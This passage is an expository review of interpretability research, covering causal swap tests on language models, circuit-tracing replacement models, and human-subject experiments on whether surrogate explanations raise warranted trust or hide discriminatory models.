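Suppose the network must decide whether 1.00 is between 2.00 and 6.00 in the first run, and whether 9.50 is between 3.00 and 8.00 in the second. The answer to both is "no", because the first amount is too low and the second too high. We then copy the value of "above the lower limit" from the second run into the first. According to the left-boundary algorithm, the first run should switch to "yes", because 1.00 is below 6.00 and now counts as above the lower limit. Copying the second run's answer instead would have given "no".

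A value like this could be spread across many of the 4,096 numbers in Alpaca's activity at one point, so swapping individual neurons might miss it. The researchers therefore trained a rotation, which describes the same activity along new axes, just as a location can be described by its distance north-east and south-east instead of north and east. They then swapped values along some of the new axes. The baselines in the table use a random rotation instead.

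The two boundary algorithms fitted much better than the other two. Both can describe the same network, since a network that checks both limits also checks the lower one. The scores somewhat overstate the fit, because each is the highest across all the layers and positions tested, from the best of three training runs. Wu and colleagues caution that a perfect score would not rule out other correct descriptions. A low score would not prove that an algorithm is absent, since the search may have missed it.

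The rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so the search might have created the pattern it was meant to find. To check this, the researchers trained a rotation with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 and tested it with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. Swap accuracy was 94% on the first pair and 95% on the second. It was still 83% when they added irrelevant text, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". They also ran the search on an untrained network of the same design. Swap accuracy there was at most 69%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer, and it fell to 0% in all the robustness checks.

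### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

A successful swap is weaker evidence when the researcher may redescribe the network's activity freely. Suppose a network stores x, y and z, then adds all three in one step. A researcher redescribes the stored numbers as (x + y, x − y, z). The input (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, −1, 3), and (4, 5, 6) becomes (9, −1, 6). Swapping the 9 into the first triple gives (9, −1, 3), which converts back to x = 4, y = 5 and z = 3. The network outputs 12, as predicted, even though the separate sum x + y comes from the researcher's description and not from a step in the network.

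*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result. If the redescription, or *map*, can be arbitrarily complicated, then any algorithm for a task can be fitted perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps, that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that each layer can be set to produce any given output. Under these conditions, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activity, compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself, and choose new activity that leads to the predicted output, so passing the swap test gives no information about how the network works.

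Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where an earlier sentence had introduced Juana and Kristi. With a complicated map, an algorithm for this task reached nearly perfect swap accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But in a second task, which asked whether two pairs of items were alike in the same way, one of the three proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% swap accuracy even with the complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues think those maps were still not powerful enough.

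One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as the rotations used on Alpaca. In the sentence task, the accuracy of such maps rose as the model learned the task, as expected if they were detecting something it had learned. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have been doing part of the task. Networks also may not store values in a way that a rotation can find. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no counterexample in a pretrained large language model, but they cite small recurrent networks that store symbols in a form no simple map can separate. Restricting the maps therefore relies on a reasonable working assumption, which researchers should state along with the result.

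Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and connect it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any program. Geiger and his co-authors are willing to keep a loose definition of implementing an algorithm, since researchers can use even a complicated map to control the network. But they argue that a good *explanation* must do more, and in particular should help predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the same way, and we explain this by a general algorithm for comparing pairs, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too.

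This seems to be the best answer to the objection because it comes with a test that an overfitted map is likely to fail. In the sentence task, Sutter and colleagues found that swap accuracy was low when the test sentences used names the map had not seen in training. The maps had done well on new examples in the main experiments, so testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough. The checks on Alpaca were more demanding because they changed the limits, the wording and the answers.

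Accepting this reply weakens the meaning of "the network runs this algorithm." *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether such explanations are unique, and Sutter and colleagues cite it as showing that several algorithms can fit the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even when two models agree exactly under all corresponding interventions, this may not reveal where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. For an applicant, the useful claim would be the narrower one that the lender's network behaves as if it compares income with 40,000, including when engineers change the result of that comparison, and that this holds for kinds of applicants the engineers had not used to find it.

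### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses swap tests to overturn a plausible explanation of how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama's internal activity for the twelve months forms a circle, like the numbers on a clock, so the plausible explanation was that the model moves six places around this circle from August to February.

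Alternatively, Llama might do ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so Llama would first compute 6 + 8 = 14 and later convert 14 to February. The two algorithms give the same answers but store different intermediate values. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would look the same inside the model under the clock algorithm but different under addition.

To test this, the researchers copied activity from the month questions into plain addition problems. Activity from "six months after August" tended to make the model output 14. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different outputs, which counts against the clock algorithm. The predicted sum appeared in more than 60% of swaps, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Copying in the other direction also worked. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a month question with "February".

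Overfitted maps are unlikely to explain these results, because Feucht and colleagues used simple maps, trained them on each task separately, and then swapped activity between tasks. Their explanation also helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but swaps show that it can still compute the correct sum, 30. On month questions that the model answered incorrectly, 63% of swaps revealed the correct sum. Many of the errors must therefore arise when the model converts the sum to a month, which a surrogate fitted only to Llama's answers could not have shown.

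The explanation is incomplete, though. When the researchers copied sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours, the success rate was as low as about 40% on some tasks. In another experiment, they changed the sum by adjusting particular patterns in the activity, but had to amplify these patterns tenfold to control the answer.

Other tests have failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the digit that a model carries from one column to the next in long addition. It trained a rotation for each of two versions of the model, but on new problems only 1.6% and 12.5% of swaps gave the predicted answer. The carried digit might still be stored somewhere else or in a more complicated form. But these results show that a network can fail the test when researchers restrict the map, even for an algorithm as simple as long addition.

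Researchers can only test algorithms that somebody has thought of. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) therefore had language models propose explanations for parts of a network and test them by intervention. They tried this on 84 partly artificial networks whose parts had known explanations. The language models produced useful explanations, but none of the four was consistently the best.

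### Replacing parts of the network with readable ones

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that doesn't require guessing the algorithm in advance. The researchers built a *replacement model* by substituting more readable parts for some of the network's original ones, and studied how the new parts interact.

A language model of this kind has two main types of component. Attention layers move information between words, and layers called MLPs process the information at each word. The researchers kept the attention layers and replaced the MLPs with millions of *features*. A feature is a unit that becomes active in response to something people can often recognise, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5. To train the features, the researchers minimised

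mismatch with the MLPs' outputs + λ × penalty for active features

A higher λ makes fewer features active at once, which makes the model easier to read but usually less exact. LIME involves the same kind of compromise between fidelity and simplicity. In the largest version for a small 18-layer model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features were active at each word or piece of a word.

The replacement model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder to match than ordinary text, because the researchers used only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, anyone who used the replacement as a global surrogate would often be describing behavior that differs from the original's.

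To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for a single prompt. They fix the attention patterns at their original values and add an error term for whatever the features miss. If an MLP outputs 5.0 at some point and the features give 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but it would do so however badly the features performed, so the match is no evidence that the local model is faithful. The error terms are also unexplained. When the researchers gave a model a garbled request to write malicious software, almost everything active on the garbled text was error, so they could not trace why the model refused.

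The result is a graph of which features influence which others. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two main kinds of calculation running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, the other works out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95.

Matching outputs would not show that the model runs the proposed algorithm, so the researchers tested the graphs by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicts, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

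Two broader checks gave similarly mixed results:

- The researchers compared how strongly one feature should affect another, according to the graph, with what happened when they switched the first one off. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ordered the effects perfectly.
- They made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the consequences. One layer later, the similarity in direction was about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

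The checks on individual examples were also fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. They acknowledge that a replacement model could reproduce the original's activity perfectly and still use different mechanisms.

Keeping the attention patterns fixed creates another gap. In one example, the model chooses the year the Second World War ended from three options, and correctly picks (B), 1945. The graph shows a feature for the correct option leading to the answer "B", but it doesn't show how the model recognised that 1945 was correct. A reader could easily mistake such a graph for a full explanation, though it omits the most important part.

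Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights and described the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps. Replacement models have since matched their originals more closely in some settings. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a small, 0.6-billion-parameter language model agreed with the original on 98.7% of next words. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 50% because the prompts were different. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still cites a match of about 50% for varied text.

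*DifFRACT* (2026) extended the method to an image generator, replacing all 32 MLPs without adding error terms. The generator still produced essentially the same pictures for 512 prompts. This is good evidence that the features capture most of what affects the image, but weaker evidence about mechanisms.

### Do non-specialists trust such explanations?

There is very little evidence on whether non-experts can make productive use of explanations of a network's internal mechanisms. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a tool for letting non-experts examine a language model's internals, reports that earlier work had not addressed this question. It also reports that almost all research on how people read explanations concerns other methods, mostly ones that score the importance of each input.

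The closest evidence on trust comes from *Neural Transparency* (2025), which tested an interface that shows users how their instructions to a chatbot change its internal activity. Participants said they trusted the system more after using the interface, but they were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. *Neural Transparency* presents this as a good result, because it suggests that the interface built trust without giving people a false sense of control.

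But if people trust a system more without feeling better able to predict it, they may be responding to an impression of openness rather than to anything they learned about the system. Repeating the study with a better and a worse chatbot would help show whether the added trust was warranted. The interface also showed activity inside the model rather than a readable algorithm. No study seems to have tested whether non-specialists trust an algorithm more because it passed a swap test, or whether they could tell it apart from one that failed.

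## Experiments on whether a surrogate raises trust

Several researchers have tested how explanations affect people's trust in a model, but few used a surrogate. In *Are you sure?*, the study closest to this question, Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020) measured how far people followed a black box's advice with and without a surrogate.

### Predicting students' grades

Burkart, Robert and Huber recruited 80 people online to predict the final grades of Portuguese secondary-school students, on a scale from 0 to 20. For each student, a participant read 14 facts, such as weekly study time and absences, and made a first prediction. The participant then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Everyone did this for five students. Twenty people received each of four kinds of advice:

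- predictions from a linear model, with the features that raised or lowered grades marked in green and red
- predictions from a random forest, with no explanation
- predictions from the same forest, with a LIME surrogate for the student in question
- predictions from the same forest, with LIME explanations for three representative students, chosen by SP-LIME to serve as a global explanation

The experimenters measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first prediction toward the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who ignores the model scores 0, and someone who adopts its prediction scores 1. The measure is undefined if the first prediction equals the model's, and it can be large even when the prediction hardly changes. For example, someone who first predicts 12 and then adopts the model's prediction of 13 scores 1.

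| Advice | Error of first prediction | Weight of advice | Error of second prediction | Usefulness rating (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 6.48 | 0.59 | 5.12 | 5.35 |
| Forest alone | 6.32 | 0.42 | 4.51 | 5.45 |
| Forest with local surrogate | 6.01 | 0.56 | 3.70 | 5.55 |
| Forest with global surrogate | 6.12 | 0.55 | 3.93 | 5.43 |

Adding a surrogate raised participants' reliance on the forest by about a third, although the forest was the same. The extra reliance was justified because the forest's average error was 2.90 grade points, less than half the participants' own.

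But people relied just as much on the linear model, whose average error was 4.64. The experimenters had told each group its model's error, but each participant saw only one model and had no second figure to compare it with. Following the linear model was also sensible for people whose own predictions were off by more than six points. Still, warranted trust should be lower for a worse model, and there is no sign of that here.

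Burkart and colleagues describe their major finding differently, saying that people did not take up interpretable models more than black boxes, with or without explanations. This is right for black boxes with explanations, since 0.59 is close to 0.56 and 0.55. But it doesn't fit well with their data on unexplained black boxes, because people followed the linear model significantly more than the unexplained forest. A better summary would be that people relied least on the unexplained forest, and that it mattered little whether they saw an interpretable model or a surrogate.

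The usefulness ratings hardly differed between groups. The group that saw only the forest's predictions, with no explanations, still rated the explanations' usefulness at 5.45, so the ratings may reflect general satisfaction with the advice. Participants did not rate their trust, so the experiment provides evidence about reliance but not stated trust.

The instructions may also have contributed to the result. Everyone who received the forest's advice read that forests are sometimes treated as black boxes and that nobody can say with certainty how they reach a prediction. One group then got no explanation. The surrogates may therefore have restored confidence that the warning had reduced. A vendor who gave no such warning might gain less from adding a surrogate. Testing this would have required a fifth group that saw the forest's predictions without the warning.

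The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The local surrogate raised the weight of advice by 0.37 standard deviations and the global one by 0.28. With 20 people per group, such differences would normally be far from significant. They become significant if each person's five predictions count as separate observations, but someone who ignores the advice about one student will probably ignore it about the next. If each person's answers were correlated at 0.5, five answers would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and neither difference would be significant. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it would be risky to rely on it alone.

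### Deeper trees and two kinds of trust

In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) asked people separately about their trust in a black box and in its surrogate. They told 57 psychology students that an AI had learned to predict a wine's region from seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity, and was now nearly perfect. The students had to learn to make the same predictions. Three groups could consult a decision tree that approximated the AI and was one, two or three levels deep. A fourth group had no tree.

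The students classified 60 wines with feedback and then 60 without. Those with a tree also did a final round without the tree. At several points, all students rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 9, and those with a tree also rated their trust in the tree's explanation.

Students with deeper trees reported more trust in both the AI and the tree. Trust in the AI tended to rise with each level of depth, while trust in the tree was similar at depths one and two and much higher at depth three, where some ratings came close to the top of the scale. Students who trusted the tree more also tended to trust the AI more, with a correlation of 0.46 before training, 0.60 after training and 0.74 after the first test.

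This correlation doesn't show that trusting the tree made students trust the AI. Students gave both ratings on the same scale in the same set of questions, so anyone inclined to choose high numbers would have rated both highly. The depth of the tree also affected both ratings. The rise in the correlation over time is uncertain too. The published statistics imply that only 44 students had a tree, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from about 0.19 to 0.66 for the first correlation and from 0.57 to 0.85 for the last. A correlation of 0.74 also leaves about 45% of the variation in one rating unexplained by the other, so some students may well have trusted the tree and the AI to different degrees.

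Students with no tree generally trusted the AI more than those with a tree of depth one or two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an explanation that is too simple may reduce trust compared with no explanation. This is plausible, because a student who has heard that an AI is nearly perfect may be disappointed by a tree with a single question, much like the loan officer who thought an income threshold was a crude way to lend money. Such a loss of trust would be unwarranted, because the AI was equally good in every group. But Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this difference in trust could be due to chance, and the group without a tree had only 13 students.

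They also treat a tree's depth as a measure of its fidelity, but report no fidelity figure for any of the three trees. A deeper tree usually matches the black box at least as well as a shallower one on the data used to build it, but it also contains more detail and takes longer to use. Students with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long over each decision as those with the shallowest.

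The students' accuracy was very similar with all three trees. This suggests that the deeper trees may not have predicted much better, although the feedback could also have helped students with shallow trees catch up. The students may therefore have trusted the deepest tree for its detail, regardless of its fidelity. Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who work hard to use a system justify the effort by deciding that it deserves their trust.

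An experimenter could separate depth from fidelity by adding tests to a shallow tree that don't change its answers. Suppose the one-level tree assigns every wine with high alcohol to region A. The experimenter could add a test of colour intensity below that branch and assign the wine to region A whatever the result. The new tree would be deeper but give the same answers, so if people trusted it more, fidelity could not be the reason.

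### When people can see the model itself

A participant may distrust a surrogate because it might not match the black box. Experiments in which participants see the actual model remove this reason for doubt, so they test explanations under favourable conditions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the experimenters chose apartments and formulas so that the predictions were almost always the same. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model.

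In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. But they did not follow the model more closely. Their own estimates differed from its predictions by $155,000 on average, compared with $151,000 for people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. The third experiment used the weight of advice and also found no significant difference between these groups. On ordinary apartments, participants in the first two experiments would have made smaller errors if they had adopted the model's predictions.

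In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than those who saw only the eight-feature model's output, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower prices.

Seeing the formula could also make people worse at catching mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, people who saw the formula valued this apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who did not. The first two experiments showed a similar gap.

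Participants probably overlooked the strange layout because they had too much to look at. When the experimenters added a message that the apartment might be an outlier, both groups valued it at $1.27 million. There was also no gap in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. A surrogate also adds material to the screen, so it might distract a loan officer from an unusual application, but these experiments did not test that.

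These results seem to conflict with the grades experiment, where people relied more on a readable linear model than on an unexplained forest. The apartment experiments are better evidence on whether readability itself increases reliance, because the third had about 200 people per group, compared with 20 in the grades experiment, and tested different presentations of almost identical advice. However, they do not refute the finding about surrogates, because no participant was given a surrogate.

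A third group of researchers found that explanations could reduce reliance. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, had people run an imaginary bread shop and decide how many loaves to order each day before knowing the demand. The analysis covered 609 participants. For 30 rounds, most of them could replace their order with an AI's recommendation.

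| What participants saw besides the recommendation | Share of rounds in which they followed it |
| --- | --- |
| General information only | 45.2% |
| The reasoning behind the AI's design | 46.5% |
| A decision tree of the AI's steps | 39.9% |
| Both the reasoning and the tree | 35.7% |
| The AI's running profit beside their own | 48.2% |

People who saw both explanations followed the AI significantly less than those who saw only general information. The tree alone had a smaller effect, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.074). The algorithm works through the steps of such a tree, so the explanation was not misleading. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation made people overconfident that they could do it better. But only 8.5% of all participants earned more than the AI, and always following it would have raised profits by about 10% on average.

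The experiment also varied how predictable demand was. Some participants faced demand between 450 and 550 loaves, and others between 50 and 950. The second group followed the AI more often, in 48.3% of rounds compared with 37.5%. But they trusted it less by the end, with an average rating of 3.82 out of 7 compared with 4.82, although the two groups had begun with similar levels of trust in business AI. People facing unpredictable demand may have trusted their own judgement even less than they trusted the AI's. Whether uncertainty appears to raise or lower trust in AI therefore depends on whether trust is measured by reliance or by ratings.

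### Understanding more without trusting more

If surrogates build trust by helping people understand the black box, then people who understand a model better should trust it more. Cheng, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), using a linear model that made admissions decisions for a master's programme. They divided 199 people among five groups. Four groups explored the model through different interfaces, and the fifth saw only a list of the features the model used.

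Two of the interfaces showed how the features added up to a decision, and two let people change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. People who used the one interface that did both answered about 7.5 of 12 questions about the model correctly, compared with 4.6 in the comparison group, which saw only the list. Yet their trust was almost the same. The comparison group's average rating was 4.46 out of 7, and the averages in the other four groups were at most 0.24 points higher.

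With about 40 people per group, each difference was uncertain by roughly half a point in either direction, so these comparisons would miss a modest effect. The safest conclusion is that a large gain in understanding did not produce a comparably large gain in trust.

The participants' comments help explain this. Some objected to a machine making the final decision, however it worked. One thought that an algorithm could not allow for exceptional circumstances, and another wanted the chance to argue their case to an admissions officer. A surrogate could not resolve these objections, because they do not depend on how the model reaches its decisions.

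Another participant complained that "the mystery variables have a lot of weight". Cheng and colleagues had hidden the names of some features to check whether people learned from the interface or relied on what they already believed about admissions. This participant had learned something about the model that gave them a sensible reason not to trust it fully. Average trust could stay the same if an explanation reassured some people and worried others, so researchers should also look at how individual ratings change.

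### Rules for boiling an egg

Some experiments report that explanations do raise stated trust. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) explained a Bayesian optimiser, an algorithm that searches for good settings by building a statistical model of how settings affect the result. They sampled this model at many points, grouped similar points, and described the groups with rules. The rules are much like a surrogate, but they summarise where good settings lie rather than explain a single decision.

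In one experiment, 213 participants had to adjust an imaginary machine to make perfect soft-boiled eggs. For the first three eggs, they saw only the optimiser's recommended settings. For the next three, they also saw an explanation in the form of rules, a bar chart or ordinary text. They might read, for example, that they should leave the altitude alone and set the ratio of yolk to white between 0.6 and 0.7. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%, and the average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The three formats did not differ significantly.

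Participants always saw the explanations in the second half, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They also succeeded almost twice as often in that half, and people tend to think better of a system that has just helped them succeed. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that success may have influenced participants' confidence and sense of understanding. They add that trust may have risen because the explanations were faithful to the optimiser.

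The explanations also contained better advice. The experimenters had deliberately made some of the recommended settings slightly wrong, and the explanations showed which settings to change and roughly what values to try. A participant could have benefited from this advice without learning anything about how the optimiser worked.

The changes in questionnaire scores also fit these alternatives. Scores for familiarity rose, as they would with practice alone. So did scores for people's general readiness to trust automation, which an explanation of one egg machine should hardly affect. The score for understanding and predictability did not rise significantly, although in two separate questions people reported understanding the recommendations and the machine better. A fairer test would give half the participants the explanations first, or include a group that never received any.

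### Professional sleep scorers

Most of these participants were students or online workers, who may react differently from people who use such models in their jobs. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professionals who mark brief sleep disruptions, called arousals, in overnight recordings. A neural network suggested where the arousals were. The professionals saw only these suggestions in one mode, and in the other they also saw the network's confidence and which parts of the signals had influenced it.

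The network in the second mode was as complex as in the first, and nobody could follow it in full, although Kraft and colleagues call this mode a "white box". Its explanations came from DeepLIFT, the method that twin systems can use to weight features, rather than from a surrogate.

When the professionals used the network to review their own scoring, their median performance at finding individual arousals was about 30% better with the explanations than without. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor or no changes.

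The study was unusually realistic because the eight professionals were doing their real task, but using a different patient's recording for each combination of mode and timing seriously weakens the comparison. The network happened to find 95% of arousals in the recording reviewed with explanations, but only 85% in the one reviewed without them. The review with explanations also came later, when the professionals had more practice. Some of the 30% improvement may therefore be due to better suggestions and experience. Also, if seven out of eight people approve of a system, the true share among all such professionals could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to nearly all.

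### How small an effect the experiments could find

A finding of "no difference" means more when more people took part. The table below gives the smallest difference between two groups that an experiment of each size would detect four times out of five. Differences are measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The figures assume one measurement per person, so experiments that average several answers can detect somewhat smaller differences.

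| Experiment | People per group | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 14 | 1.1 |
| Burkart and colleagues | 20 | 0.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues | about 40 | 0.6 |
| Altintas and colleagues | about 100 | 0.4 |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, third experiment | about 200 | 0.3 |

The two experiments that gave people a surrogate for a black box's predictions are the two smallest. When experiments this small find a statistically significant effect, they tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance. The larger experiments showed people the actual model and found either no increase in reliance or a decrease.

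Even with more participants, the two small experiments could not have shown whether people would trust a false explanation just as much, because neither compared a faithful surrogate with an unfaithful one. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment did use surrogates they had designed to mislead.

The participants also had little to lose. In the grades experiment, each grade point of error cost a participant one cent. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues would question whether that is enough for trust to exist. Someone refused a mortgage has much more at stake and usually sees only one explanation, with no chance to compare the black box's next five predictions with the truth.

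### Following the right advice

Even a well-measured increase in reliance could be good or bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They argue that neither trust ratings nor the overall rate at which people follow advice can show this.

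Ten of the experiments used two measures that require people to decide once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a loan officer and the black box disagree on 30 applications. The black box is right in 20 cases and the officer is right in the other 10. Without a surrogate, she switches to the black box's answer in 15 cases. With a surrogate, she switches in 23, but the additional switches could be mostly to right answers or mostly to wrong ones.

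| | Switches when the black box is right | Switches when she is right | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct final decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No surrogate | 10 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 15 |
| Surrogate, first possibility | 18 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 50% | 23 |
| Surrogate, second possibility | 15 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 75% | 20% | 17 |

In the first possibility, the surrogate helps her recognise good advice. In the second, it mostly leads her to defer to the black box more often. She then makes more correct decisions, but only because the black box is right in most of these disagreements. With a worse black box, the same deference would lead her to make more wrong decisions.

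The average weight of advice also cannot distinguish better judgement from greater deference. Burkart and colleagues collected a first prediction, a second prediction and the true grade for every student, so they could have checked whether surrogates made people move further towards good advice than towards bad, but they report only averages for each group.

The experiments in the review give little reason to expect that explanations alone will improve people's judgement. Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations, the kind LIME produces, among the methods with no effect on appropriate reliance. They report better results for methods that make people think about the case themselves. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, seeing the formula did not make people worse at catching the model's mistakes if they had first estimated the prices themselves.

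Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Experienced loan officers might notice an implausible explanation from a surrogate more quickly than novices would, or they might be too busy to read it.

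## Experiments on whether people notice an unfaithful or flattering surrogate

Testing whether people notice a misleading surrogate requires a black box that they would reject if they could read it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani built one for bail decisions and asked law students whether they would trust it.

### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani first showed 47 law students a list of 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones a bail model should use. All the students knew at least something about how courts decide bail. They objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

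The researchers then built a black box that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. One of its rules labeled a Black man as risky if he did not pay rent. The model was about 83% accurate at predicting whether defendants would flee or reoffend. Because it was a short set of rules, the researchers could show it to one group of students to find out what they thought of the model itself. Other groups saw one of three surrogates, built with a modified version of MUSE.

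In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw one set of rules and answered yes or no to whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| Rules the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the black box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The black box itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, and jail and court records | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
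| Surrogate with jail and court records only | 98.2% | 88% |

These percentages imply groups of only 9 to 11 people. About one student in eleven trusted the black box after reading its real rules, compared with about eight in nine of those who read the surrogate with only jail and court records. This gap would arise by chance in roughly one of a thousand experiments of this size, so the main result is fairly secure. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that including the facts the students wanted made a misleading surrogate more persuasive.

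The students wrongly assumed that the black box used the same features as the surrogate. They could not have discovered the deception by reading these rules more carefully, because nothing in them indicated that the black box used race.

Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned everyone that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Most students who saw a surrogate that left out race and gender trusted the black box anyway. Since every group received the warning, we can't tell whether it had a small effect or none. A law student may not realise that "correlational" means the model could use race even if the rules never mention it. The researchers did not test a warning that said this directly.

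The students' written reasons depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. This may be partly because the earlier survey had asked them which facts a model should ignore. People who had not just answered that question might pay less attention to race and gender and be less suspicious of a surrogate that revealed them.

In a follow-up, the remaining six students used MUSE to explore several surrogates of the same black box and could ask how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the black box afterwards. This is encouraging, but with so few people, the true share who would trust it could be anywhere from almost zero to about 64%. The method also works only if users know what to ask and the company gives them an honest tool, and a company engaged in fairwashing would have good reason not to provide one.

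### Accurate details that mislead

A vendor can also win unwarranted trust without a misleading surrogate. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) asked 83 people to judge whether candidates would pass the bar exam, with help from a model that predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that every candidate would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

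All participants saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and information about who developed the model. One group also saw accuracy statistics. Another saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's features and three similar past candidates. Everything on the screen was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

The similar candidates resemble the explanations that a twin system gives, but the screen showed their actual exam results, not the model's predictions for them. Only some of the Black men in the data had failed, so the display helped to hide that the model would have predicted failure for all of them.

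People who saw all the details agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and also agreed with it more often when it was wrong. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Only three people in the experiment partly identified what the model used, and nobody identified it fully.

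Each participant saw only eight predictions, so it is understandable that nobody worked out the rule. But the extra details contained no information about how the model worked, so they should not have made people more confident. The fact that they did supports the suspicion that the students in the wine experiment trusted the deepest tree because of its detail.

### Faithful and random highlights

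*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied the quality of the model and of the explanation separately. Participants sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted the same tweets again with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The worst classifier was a copy of the best one, trained on reversed labels.

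Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the four that had most influenced the classifier or four picked at random. Highlighted words are a much simpler explanation than a surrogate that people can read and apply to new cases.

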